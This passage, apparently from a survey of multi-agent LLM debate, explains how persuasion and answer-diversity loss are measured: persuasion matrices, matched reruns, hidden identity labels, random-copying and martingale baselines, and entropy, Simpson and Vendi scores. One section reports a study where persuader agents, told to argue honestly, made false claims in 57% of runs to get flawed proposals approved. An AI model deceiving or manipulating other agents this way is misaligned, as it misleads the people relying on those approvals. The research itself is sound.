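$$P_{ij} = \frac{\#\{t : a_{j,t-1} \neq a_{i,t-1},\; a_{j,t} = a_{i,t-1}\}}{\#\{t : a_{j,t-1} \neq a_{i,t-1}\}},$$

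where # means "the number of rounds $t$ for which". With several questions, the experimenter adds up both counts over all questions before dividing. In the first worked question, three of the five agents started with the right answer, B, and all five ended on C, which gives this matrix:

| Persuader | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | All listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 6 |
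| Agent 2 | 1 of 1 | – | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 5 |
| Agent 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Agent 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | – | 1 of 1 | 4 of 7 |
| Agent 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | – | 2 of 7 |

Agent 4, the only one to start with C, has the highest rate. Agents 2 and 5 have two adoptions each, but agent 5 had more opportunities because its first answer, D, differed from every other agent's.

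Agent 2 scores 2 of 5 even though no one adopted its initial answer. It switched to C after round 0 and got credit when agents 1 and 3 later did the same. The matrix counts nine adoptions although only four agents switched, because each switch gives full credit to every agent holding the winning answer.

A fairer rule splits the credit for each switch equally among the agents that held the adopted answer in the previous round. Agents 2 and 5 switched to C when only agent 4 held it, so agent 4 gets full credit for both. When agent 1 switched, three agents held C, so each gets a third of the credit. When agent 3 switched, four agents held it, so each gets a quarter. In total, agent 4 gets credit for 2.58 of the four switches, agents 2 and 5 for 0.58 each, and agent 1 for 0.25.

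The crediting rule can change which agent looks most persuasive. Across the two worked questions, full credit gives agent 2 the highest rate, 4 of 9 (44%), although it abandoned its first answer both times. With split credit and the same opportunities, agent 4 has the highest rate, 22%, and agent 2 has 14%.

Neither rule shows whether the listener would have reached the answer alone, so an experimenter also has to count how often $j$ moves to $i$'s answer when simply asked again.

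An agent can also look persuasive because it happens to hold a good answer. Other agents adopted Agent 4's answer in 4 of 7 opportunities on the first question but in none of 5 on the second, where it started with a wrong answer. Agent 1's rate went from 1 of 6 to 3 of 5. A model that is right more often will tend to look more persuasive, even if its arguments are no better than the others'.

### Replaying a round with one message changed

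A more direct test is to change one agent's message and keep everything else fixed. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) calls this a matched rerun. The experimenter removes a message or shuffles its tokens, runs the listener again and compares its answers from the two runs. If agent 2 still moves to C without agent 4's message, the experimenter does not attribute the move to agent 4.

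Removing messages one at a time can also understate agents' influence. Before the last round of the first worked question, four agents held C. If any three of their messages would have been enough to make Agent 3 switch, removing a single message would change nothing, and none of the four agents would get credit for a switch they caused together. The experimenter would also have to remove messages in combination.

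The experimenter can also swap the answer within a message. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed a message's conclusion but kept its cited evidence and step-by-step format. In all 11 combinations of receiving model and question set, changing a right conclusion to a wrong one lowered the receiver's accuracy, and correcting a wrong one restored it. Receivers therefore responded to the conclusion, so a matrix may attribute influence to an agent when most of it comes from the agent's answer.

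Batra and colleagues replay the first discussion round with the peers' full messages, only their answers, only their reasoning, or nothing from them. They use $\log p(Y) - \log p(X)$ to measure how far the listener's preference shifts from its own answer, X, toward the peer's, Y. This measure can show influence too weak to change the recorded answer. Whether the peers' answers or their reasoning had more effect depended on the model.

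They also tested when agents change their minds by forcing them to answer before they had written any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their answers in discussion, the forced answer already matched the new answer they went on to write in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when they revised without seeing peers. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. An agent's stated reason for switching is therefore weak evidence of who persuaded it, because the agent often writes that reason after making its choice.

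### Assigning sides

Assigning each agent an answer to defend separates its skill at arguing from the quality of the answers it would choose. If every agent argues for every answer in turn, no agent benefits from starting with the best one.

Assigning an agent a position measures how well it argues on command, which may differ from how well it argues for its own answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models debated subjective questions in front of a judge. They persuaded the judge more often when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, but their arguments for positions they did not hold tended to get higher quality ratings. The second debater also had an advantage, so experiments should also vary the speaking order.

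In a supplementary experiment, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* forced one agent to disagree with another on opinion questions. Qwen3.8-27B's endorsement of its earlier position fell from 6.76 to 5.54 after the forced argument, compared with 6.26 after an ordinary discussion. But the probability of its chosen option fell by only 2.5 points, so a matrix of adopted answers would not show most of this effect.

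### Hiding whose answer is whose

*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) avoids the credit problem by letting each agent read only one peer. Choi, Zhu and Li run five copies of a model at temperature 1 and look at pairs that disagree. **Conformity** is the share of cases in which the agent then gives its peer's previous answer. This is the persuasion matrix's entry averaged over all pairs. It is broader than conformity as defined earlier because it includes changes that would have happened anyway. **Obstinacy** is the share in which the agent repeats its own answer. In the remaining cases, the agent gives a third answer.

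They model an agent as holding a certain weight on each possible answer. Reading a message adds weight to its answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If $\alpha$ is the weight before reading, $w$ the weight that a message adds, and $A$ the total afterwards, then

$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{A}.$$

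Suppose an agent has weight 3 on its own answer and 1 on its peer's. If each message adds 1 to the answer it supports, the weights become 4 and 2, and the agent is twice as likely to keep its answer as to switch. If the peer's message adds 3 because it comes from another agent, the weights become 4 and 4, and the agent is equally likely to give either answer.

Choi and colleagues remove this difference by hiding which answer is the agent's own. For copies of one model, the $\alpha$ terms cancel on average, because each copy is as likely to be the reader as the peer. Conformity and obstinacy should then be equal. The table gives the results on medical questions from MMLU.

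| Model | Conformity, labels shown | Obstinacy, labels shown | Conformity, labels hidden | Obstinacy, labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

With labels, Qwen2.5-32B was about four times as likely to adopt its peer's answer as to keep its own, and hiding the labels removed nearly all of that difference. Across five models and four sets of questions, the gap between conformity and obstinacy was larger with labels in 18 of 20 cases, though many of these differences were small. With labels hidden, the gaps should be zero on average, but some were as large as 15.7 points in favour of obstinacy. If that is sampling noise, a label effect of under ten points in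 a single case means little. The effects for the two Qwen models were mostly much larger.

The anonymous prompt changed more than the labels. In the standard prompt, the agent sees its own answer first and is then asked to update it "based on the following other agents' opinions". In the anonymous prompt, it sees both answers listed as opinions from agents, in random order. Some of the apparent deference may therefore be a response to the instruction or to the peer's answer always coming last. Batra and colleagues ran a cleaner test by attributing identical text either to the listener or to another agent, and this change alone substantially altered the text's influence. They also found that a stated track record shifted the models' preferences more than a professional title did.

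Hiding the labels reduced harmful persuasion more than helpful persuasion. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B agents that had the right answer and read a wrong one switched to a wrong answer 64.3% less often. Agents that had a wrong answer and read the right one corrected themselves 14.9% less often. Yet accuracy stayed largely the same for the three models that Choi and colleagues checked. Their theory predicts this, because hiding a label gives the agents no new information about the question.

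Anonymity could do harm if one agent really is an expert. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B agents different roles and found that when identities were hidden, agents adopted answers a third less often, whether the answers came from an agent told to act as a doctor or from a general assistant. This does not settle whether anonymity does harm, because the doctor and the assistant were about equally accurate and the published prompt numbers the peers' messages without naming their roles. The rates (52.2% and 34.8% for the doctor) could also come from as few as 23 cases.

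### Persuasion between frontier models

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can talk other agents into decisions they should not make. In three tasks, one agent asks another to approve a data-handling proposal, a piece of code or a draft report, and every request has grounds for rejection by design. The persuader can send up to four messages and is prompted to persuade without making things up.

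The results form a matrix with one entry per persuader, target and task. Each entry is a regression coefficient that measures how much the instruction to persuade raised the target's approval rate above a baseline without it. When a task has only one scenario, the coefficient is the difference between the two rates. Unlike an adoption rate, the coefficient accounts for approvals that the target would have given anyway.

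Averaged over the three tasks, the instruction raised approvals by 18.9 points. Of the 50 entries that Smith and colleagues could test, 29 were significantly positive, one was significantly negative and 20 were not significant.

The test could only detect large effects, so those 20 entries don't show that persuasion failed. If approvals rise from 10% to 20%, with 100 runs in each condition, the difference has a standard error of 5 points and is two standard errors from zero. Because some of 50 tests will look positive by chance, a strict correction requires about 3.3 standard errors, or more than 16 points. Smith and colleagues estimate that an effect must be at least 13 to 25 points for a single entry to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

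The average also reflects repeated attempts and false claims, not just honest persuasion. Persuaders could keep trying after a refusal, while baseline runs ended at the first decision. Despite their instructions, persuaders made false claims in 57% of runs, compared with 3.5% at baseline, and those runs produced 62% of the approvals. Leaving out runs with false claims gave a similar estimate of 17.7 points, but excluding runs based on what the persuader did makes the two conditions less comparable.

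In the other two tasks the agents were peers. When they negotiated a meeting time, persuaders got their preferred slot in 36.3% of runs, compared with 2.7% at baseline. But 34.9% of negotiations ended without a deal, often because the persuader refused a compromise offered by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average effect on the persuader's score was close to zero.

In a shared research project, one model tried to steer its colleague in an unproductive direction. The rate at which colleagues changed direction rose by 21.4 points on average, and by more than 62 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade another copy of itself. The increase was significant in 12 of 23 pairs.

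### Who yields in a moral dilemma

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses moral dilemmas, which have no right answer to complicate the question of who persuades whom. Two copies of one model receive different personas, such as an age, a nationality or a political ideology. They rate on a scale from 1 to 5 who is more to blame in a personal conflict, and if they disagree, they argue for up to five rounds.

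Liu and colleagues measure persuasion with the **self-alignment rate**, which is how often an agent's final answer matches its first in debates that end in agreement. If two agents start with different ratings and end with the same one, at most one of them has kept its rating, so their two rates average at most 50%. The average falls below 50% when some pairs compromise on a rating that neither agent held at first.

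A high self-alignment rate can mean that an agent is persuasive or that it never gives in. An agent that never gives in reaches agreement only when its opponent gives in, so its rate is 100% however weak its arguments are. The rate excludes debates in which no agent gives in, so it has to be read together with the share of debates that end in agreement.

Liu and colleagues found that personas low in openness, agreeableness and extraversion tended to have higher self-alignment rates, meaning they kept their first answers more often, but those low in openness and agreeableness also struggled to reach agreement. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, and those on the libertarian left were especially likely to keep their first answers. High rates of both agreement and self-alignment are better evidence of persuasion than either alone. Reversing the speaking order did not significantly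 change how often pairs agreed, but this check did not cover self-alignment.

### Do stronger models persuade more, and toward the truth?

The listener may matter more than the persuader. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) built a persuasion matrix from seven models, some with reasoning both on and off. On MMLU questions that the listener had first answered correctly, the persuader argued for a wrong option chosen in advance. Weaker listeners were persuaded more often, but weaker persuaders were not clearly less successful. The right answer was always option A and the wrong one option D, so a listener's preference for particular letters could have affected all of that listener's results.

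The length of a message also mattered. Persuaders succeeded 65.8% of the time when they included their reasoning and 46.3% when they left it out. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length gave 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion many times gave 70.9%. A model that writes at length can therefore look more persuasive without arguing any better. Content still mattered, because substituting another model's reasoning about the same question cut the rate to 32.4%.

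Smith and colleagues also found that no model was consistently the best persuader across their approval tasks, although the choice of persuader mattered a great deal in the research project. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) concludes that the pairing of models often matters as much as a model's general persuasiveness.

An older experiment with people found especially large differences between listeners. *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024) mixed people with agents built on GPT-4 and Llama 2 in games about the best diet. Agents changed their opinion after 43 of 134 conversations with a person (32%), while people changed theirs after 4 of 134 conversations with an agent (3%). These figures count any change of opinion and include conversations between players who already agreed, so they are not the rates at which players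 adopted their partner's opinion.

An experimenter can test whether persuasion leads toward the truth by splitting the matrix into cases where the persuader was right and the listener wrong, and cases where the reverse was true. Choi and colleagues' correction and subversion rates make this split for copies of one model. In Zhao and colleagues' matrix and Smith and colleagues' approval tasks, the persuader always argued for the wrong outcome, so they measure only harmful persuasion.

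Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, provide both halves for two different reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models discussed 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect, so exactly one was right whenever they disagreed. A randomly chosen model answered first, the other criticised its answer, and if they disagreed, the discussion could continue for two more turns.

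Debate changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. Only 148 debates ended without agreement. DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to accept Qwen3's answer than Qwen3 was to accept DeepSeek-R1's, so the more accurate model was also more persuasive. Qwen3 still benefited from debating a weaker partner. There was no control that re-asked the models without a debate, so some of the gain could come from taking a second look at the question.

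Both models gave in more often to a confident opponent, but they were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The difference in persuasiveness may also come partly from how the models wrote. DeepSeek-R1's replies during debate had a median length of 249 characters, compared with 739 for Qwen3, and 22.6% of them had 100 characters or fewer, sometimes just "yes" or "no". DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning was about as long as Qwen3's, but the prompt included only the final reply, so Qwen3 often had no argument to consider even when DeepSeek-R1 was right.

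## How is the loss of diversity measured?

Diversity measures track only how varied a group's answers are. Unlike a persuasion matrix, they don't show whose answers spread through the group.

### Counting the answers that are left

Let $p_k$ be the share of the $N$ agents that hold answer $k$ in a given round. Four measures are common:

- The **number of distinct answers** counts every answer that at least one agent holds.
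- **Answer entropy**, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, is zero when all agents agree and reaches $\log_2 K$ bits when $K$ answers are equally common.
- The **Simpson index**, $D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, is the chance that two random picks from the group give different answers, when both picks can land on the same agent. Some papers use the name for $\sum_k p_k^2$ alone, in which case a higher value means less diversity.
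- The **disagreement rate** is the share of questions on which the agents are not unanimous.

Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of different agents that hold different answers. For $N$ agents, it equals the Simpson index $D$ multiplied by $N/(N-1)$.

In round 0 of the first worked question, three agents answer B, one answers C and one answers D. The Simpson index is 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56, and the entropy is 0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464 = 1.371 bits (the terms shown are rounded). The table shows both questions through the final round.

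| Question | Round | Answers held | Distinct answers | Entropy (bits) | Simpson index | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (right answer B) | 0 | 3 B, 1 C, 1 D | 3 | 1.371 | 0.56 | 70% |
| | 1 | 3 C, 2 B | 2 | 0.971 | 0.48 | 60% |
| | 2 | 4 C, 1 B | 2 | 0.722 | 0.32 | 40% |
| | 3 | 5 C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Second (right answer A) | 0 | 3 D, 2 A | 2 | 0.971 | 0.48 | 60% |
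| | 1 | 3 A, 2 D | 2 | 0.971 | 0.48 | 60% |
| | 2 | 5 A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | 3 | 5 A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Every measure ends at its minimum on both questions, although one group is wrong and the other is right. On the second question, the majority moved from the wrong answer to the right one in round 1, and none of the measures changed. A rule that stops a discussion when entropy reaches zero would stop both discussions.

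Entropy and the Simpson index can also rank groups differently. Suppose one group of ten agents splits eight, one and one, and another splits seven to three. The first group has the higher entropy (0.92 bits against 0.88), but the second has the higher Simpson index (0.42 against 0.34). Entropy gives more weight to answers that only one or two agents hold, so researchers who report a small difference in diversity should check it with both measures.

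Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of answers. On the first question, this number falls from 2.6 in round 0 to 2.0, 1.6 and 1 in the following rounds. The three answers in round 0 are not equally common, so they are about as diverse as 2.6 equally common answers.

### Why small groups look less diverse

A sample of five answers from a model often misses the rarer ones, so its entropy is on average lower than the entropy of the model's answer probabilities. The first-order correction adds $(K-1)/2N$ nats to the sample's entropy, where $K$ is the number of possible answers, $N$ is the number of agents, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For three possible answers and five agents, the correction is 0.2 nats, or 0.29 bits.

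To show how large the bias is, the table gives the average results for groups of independent copies of the agent from the earlier examples. That agent gives the right answer 70% of the time, one wrong answer 20% of the time and another 10% of the time, so its true entropy is 1.16 bits.

| Agents | Distinct answers | Entropy (bits) | Entropy after correction | Simpson index | Pairwise disagreement | Disagreement rate |
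|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.65 | 1.13 | 0.31 | 46% | 65% |
| 5 | 2.08 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.37 | 46% | 83% |
| 10 | 2.54 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.41 | 46% | 97% |

Uncorrected entropy would make the group of ten look about 50% more diverse than the group of three, although all the agents are copies of one model. Only pairwise disagreement has the same expected value at every group size, so it is the safest measure for comparing experiments with different numbers of agents.

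The entropy correction works well here because $K$ is known. On a question with ten options, the experimenter doesn't know how many the model would ever choose. Setting $K$ to 10 for this agent would add 1.3 bits to the five-agent figure, making it almost a bit too high. The correction also assumes independent answers, so it applies to round 0 but not to later rounds, when agents have read one another's answers. Within one experiment, researchers can compare uncorrected values across rounds if the group size and the number of readable answers stay the same.

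### What random copying would do

A fall in entropy doesn't show that agents weighed one another's arguments. Entropy would also tend to fall if, in each round, every agent copied the answer of a randomly chosen group member, possibly itself. Such copying gives a baseline for how much convergence can happen without reasoning.

Take any two agents in the next round. With probability $1/N$ they copy the same member and agree for certain. Otherwise they copy two different members, who disagree as often as pairs did in the previous round. Pairwise disagreement therefore shrinks on average by the factor $1 - 1/N$ in every round, and so does the Simpson index:

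$$E[D_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) D_t.$$

Starting from the first worked question's 0.56, five agents would average 0.448 after one round, 0.358 after two and 0.287 after three.

The expected share of right answers doesn't change, because each agent copies a right answer with a probability equal to the share of agents that hold one. That share starts at 60% on the first question and averages 60% in every later round. But in each discussion, the answers change at random until all five agents agree. They agree on B in 60% of discussions, C in 20% and D in 20%.

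Copying does make the vote less accurate. On the first question, a vote in round 0 would have chosen B, so copying until everyone agrees produces a collapse 40% of the time. On the second question, where two of the five agents start with the right answer, it produces a correction 40% of the time. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time and share one wrong alternative, their vote is right 84% of the time. After they copy each other until all agree, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent. The group can therefore lose accuracy even when the accuracy of individual agents stays flat.

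### The martingale result

*Debate or Vote* proves a similar result for agents that do take what they read into account. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, as in Choi and colleagues' model of identity labels. Each message, including the agent's own, adds 1 to the agent's weight for the answer in that message.

Suppose all five agents start with weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each is right with probability 60%, so on average an agent reads three right answers and two wrong ones. Its weights then become 6 and 4, and its probability stays at 60%. Reading four right answers would raise the probability to 70%, and reading two would lower it to 50%, but the average over all possible outcomes is still 60%. The probability is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The process closely resembles Pólya's urn, in which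 someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour.

The experiments used five agents on seven sets of questions. The table compares the average accuracy of the group's answer with the single-agent score.

| Model | Single agent | Vote without discussion | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
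| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

The average accuracy of the individual agents barely changed across rounds, as the theory predicts, but the group's accuracy fell below the vote's for both models. Qwen2.5-7B lost the whole advantage of voting, much as it would under random copying, while Llama-3.1-8B kept about half of it. Neutral drift doesn't explain everything, though. On arithmetic, the Qwen2.5-7B vote was right 99% of the time, but after five rounds the group was right only 67% of the time, below the single agent's 81.4%.

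### Real groups converge faster

A martingale can lose diversity quickly or hardly at all. In the weight model, every round adds to an agent's total weight, so later messages move the agent less. With a starting weight of 5, the chance that two of the five agents disagree falls by 5% in the first round and levels off at about 88% of its initial value. Lower starting weights increase the first-round loss, but never above the $1/N$ lost under random copying.

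Actual groups can converge much faster than the two models allow. In both models, pairwise disagreement among seven agents falls by at most a seventh in the first round. Shu's seven judges went from 39.5% to 95.2% unanimous verdicts in one round, so their pairwise disagreement must have fallen by at least 84%. The fall would be 84% if every split panel was six to one before the discussion and four to three afterwards, and larger for any other splits.

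One reason is that agents follow majorities more than proportionally. If agents copied at random, one with zero, one, two or three allies among four peers would abandon its answer 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents that had kept a right answer when asked again. When these agents read one another's full reasoning, they abandoned that answer 96%, 61%, 25% and 6.5% of the time. Lone agents switched more often than random copying predicts, and agents in a majority switched less often.

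Strict majority-following is closer than random copying to Estornell and Liu's theorem, in which similar models can quickly settle on the initial majority's answer. With random copying, a minority of one in five would win a fifth of the time, but with strict majority-following it would never win. Strict majority-following removes all diversity in one round, but it is no less accurate than a majority vote because it returns the same answer.

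An experiment in *Debate or Vote* supports this. In one variant, agents adopted the previous round's majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise answered afresh. Although this pushed agents toward agreement, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 75.8%, which was still no better than the vote.

Random copying would no longer be neutral if the agents shared a bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* describes discussion with spin models, which physicists use for magnets whose parts tend to align. In such a model, alignment can turn a slight shared leaning into a strong collective one. That would explain why a unanimous answer can still reflect a bias that all the agents started with.

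### Diversity within one discussion and across many

Suppose a researcher runs the same discussion 100 times and every run ends unanimously, 60 times on B and 40 times on C. The entropy within each discussion is zero, but the entropy of the 100 final answers is 0.97 bits. If all 100 runs had ended on C, both entropies would be zero. The difference between the two measures matters most for creative work, where a user may want several different stories or research ideas from the same prompt.

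Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, measured both kinds for texts. They convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compare the lists pairwise, and compute the Vendi score:

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of texts. For five texts it runs from 1 (identical) to 5 (completely distinct). If any two texts are either identical or completely different, it equals the effective number of answers.

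In one set of experiments, five copies of a model wrote responses and discussed them for two rounds, then a judge picked the best version. Semantic diversity within the group declined over the rounds. Giving the agents different professions, such as lawyer or historian, made the first responses more varied, but diversity then shrank about as quickly as it did among identical agents.

Nguyen and colleagues measured diversity across runs by comparing the final outputs of five separate discussions. The results below are for LiveIdeaBench, which asks for a scientific idea from a single keyword. A model judge scored quality out of 100.

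| Model | Diversity, single agent | Diversity, standard discussion | Diversity, Creative-MAD | Quality, single agent | Quality, standard discussion | Quality, Creative-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.19 | 2.72 | 3.71 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.54 | 2.47 | 3.04 | 66.5 | 74.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.69 | 2.44 | 3.51 | 75.3 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.73 | 2.69 | 3.26 | 70.2 | 77.2 | 77.0 |

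Standard discussion improved quality and reduced diversity for all four models. Diversity across runs also fell on the other three tasks, but the falls ranged from under 1% to 15%, and several were within the noise. Choosing the best of five responses without discussion left diversity about the same as for a single agent, so the judge's selection does not explain the loss.

Nguyen and colleagues propose Creative-MAD, which gives each agent a lasting style of thinking, such as analytical or emotional, and shows it only the two peer responses least like its own. On LiveIdeaBench with Qwen3-8B, this selection produced a diversity score of 3.04, compared with 2.88 when agents saw responses from two random peers and 2.75 when they saw the two most similar responses. Quality was about the same in all three cases.

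Nguyen and colleagues also claim to prove that a fall in diversity within discussions necessarily lowers diversity across them. Random copying is a counterexample, because every discussion ends unanimously but different runs end on different answers. Two runs are then exactly as likely to disagree as two single agents. Their proof assumes that when agents within each run become more alike, the runs also become more alike, which is the claim being proved. The experiments do show diversity falling across runs, which suggests that agents drift toward responses the model already favours rather than copying at random.

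### Groups made of different models

Discussion could do more harm when the agents are different models, since they have more variety to lose. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested groups built from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimisation problems, where a program scores each proposed solution. It compared each group with the same agents working independently. On a scale from 0 to 1, discussion raised the score by 0.012 on average when all agents were copies of one model and lowered it by 0.078 when they were different models.

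Ann and colleagues published round-by-round scores for two problems. Lower scores are better for both, and the bold figures mark each group's best round in their numbering.

| Problem | Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bases (sets of whole numbers) | Copies of one model | 436 | 132 | **66** |
| | Different models | 889 | **72** | 274 |
| Erdős overlap (functions and their shifted copies) | Copies of one model | 4.61 | 1.24 | **0.62** |
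| | Different models | 1.28 | **0.30** | 0.38 |

The mixed groups did best in round 2, when agents had exchanged only critiques, and got worse in round 3, after the agents read each other's complete solutions. On the Erdős problem, they were still ahead of the single-model groups at the end. The benchmark submits the best-scoring solution from any step, so a group that got worse in round 3 kept its earlier result.

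These are scores, and the evidence that diversity itself collapsed is weaker. Ann and colleagues report that the average distance between agents' solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 after it. But their supplementary table shows that the agents never read each other's proposals in either case. The first figure is for independent proposals, and the second is for the same method with a final step that combines them. The same table lists 0.312 for debate, almost the same as for independent proposals. In another table, distance falls sharply for mixed groups, from 0.956 to 0.479 on difference bases, but this is the distance between successive solutions within a run. A small distance there means the solution has stopped changing much, which can happen whether or not the agents agree.

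Variety also mattered less than the headline result suggests. In a separate test on three problems, using different models raised the score by 0.188, but by only 0.014 without the Erdős problem. On that problem, GPT-4o gave the same simple constant function every time, and it scored better than most of the other models' proposals, so converging on it reduced the variety of solutions but improved the score.

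Critique helped groups of different models when mistakes were easy to find. On a packing problem with a weight limit, these mixed groups produced a valid solution in 10 of 10 debates, compared with 2 of 10 for copies of one model. On a problem whose rule was harder to check, choosing numbers so that no three are evenly spaced, mixed groups succeeded in 0 of 10 debates and copies of one model in 6 of 10.

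### Starting with more varied answers

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the diversity of a set of answers as the number of distinct answers in it. Its method for preserving diversity samples more answers than there are agents and starts the discussion with the subset that has the most distinct ones. In the debates it analyzed, initial diversity correlated with the gain from discussion, and discussion helped more on harder questions, where answers naturally vary more.

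They also prove that the method cannot lower the chance of success, provided that this chance never falls as the number of distinct answers rises. The proof relies heavily on that condition, and the invented 70/20/10 agent shows how the condition can fail. Ten samples would typically contain seven right answers, two of one wrong answer and one of the other. If the method picks one sample of each answer and fills the other two places at random, about 54% of the answers in the starting group will be right on average, instead of 70%. If agents then copied one another at random, the selection would lower their expected accuracy by 16 points.

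The same selection helps on a harder question. If the agent gives the right answer 20% of the time, five random samples include it in 67% of cases and ten samples in 89%. The larger pool helps only if the agents can recognise the right answer when it is in the minority. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat both standard discussion and voting on six sets of questions, but one of those methods also trains agents to state and use calibrated confidence, which gives the group a way to tell good answers from bad.

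In a related method, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, use a separate agent to filter messages between rounds, keeping the responses that disagree most with each other and with the majority. They justify this by the effective number of independent responses, $N/(1 + (N-1)\rho)$. This is the earlier correction for correlated answers to one question, except that $\rho$ is now the correlation between the agents' errors. Entropy cannot replace this measure, because agents may give different answers to one question and still tend to be wrong on the same questions.

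Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the filtered discussions were on average 2.1 to 9.7 points more accurate than standard ones and 1.1 to 5.9 points more accurate than a vote. The method also gives the agents uncertainty scores and the previous majority answer, so filtering may not explain the whole gain. Neither addition alone matched the full method's average accuracy for any model.

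### Disagreements that end badly

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, link the loss of disagreement directly to the loss of accuracy. Of the questions on which agents initially disagree and at least one is right, their **disagreement collapse rate** is the share on which the agents do not all end with the right answer. This is broader than collapse as defined earlier because it includes groups that started with a wrong majority and groups that stay split, even if most of their members are right.

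| Group | MMLU-Pro: collapse rate | MMLU-Pro: accuracy (single agent) | CommonsenseQA: collapse rate | CommonsenseQA: accuracy (single agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen3-32B | 62.7% | 66.6% (66.5%) | 81.7% | 83.6% (85.5%) |
| 3 Qwen3-32B | 31.7% | 72.1% (66.5%) | 43.4% | 85.6% (85.5%) |
| 2 Llama-3.3-70B | 62.1% | 62.0% (62.9%) | 86.4% | 83.7% (85.0%) |
| 3 Llama-3.3-70B | 36.6% | 65.2% (62.9%) | 49.4% | 84.5% (85.0%) |

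Accuracy fell by only 1.3 points despite a collapse rate of 86.4%, because the rate leaves out every question on which the two copies first agreed. The comparison between pairs and trios also needs a baseline. Two agents that disagree and copy each other at random until they agree end up wrong half the time. Three agents that are each right 70% of the time and share one wrong alternative end up wrong 43% of the time, because most of their disagreements begin with two right answers. Yao and colleagues conclude that more agents improve resilience, but part of that improvement would appear even if agents in trios behaved no differently from agents in pairs.

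GPT-5-mini also scored how far each agent echoed its peers without independent reasoning. These scores correlated strongly (0.902) with how often agents abandoned right answers. But the scoring prompt lists changing a response to match others as a sign of sycophancy, so an agent that switches often will tend to score high on both measures.

A more direct test used prompts that made agents more or less agreeable, on a scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". On CommonsenseQA, accuracy for two copies of Qwen3-32B ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% over 45 combinations, and two peacemakers scored lowest. For a mixed pair, it ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, and two troublemakers scored highest. Agreeableness seems to lower accuracy, but the range is narrow, and the best of many combinations will score higher partly by luck.

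### When is lower diversity a loss?

If the right answer is known, random copying gives a simple benchmark. If agents only copied each other at random, the chance of the group settling on the right answer would equal the share of agents who started with it. A group that settles on it more often has learned something from the discussion or from reconsidering the question, and its lower diversity is agreement on the truth. In Vamosi and Forkert's debates about cause and effect, the average accuracy of the two models rose from about 81% to 88%, and nearly all the debates ended in agreement. Random copying would have left accuracy at about 81%. A group that settles on the right answer less often than the benchmark has lost information it had.

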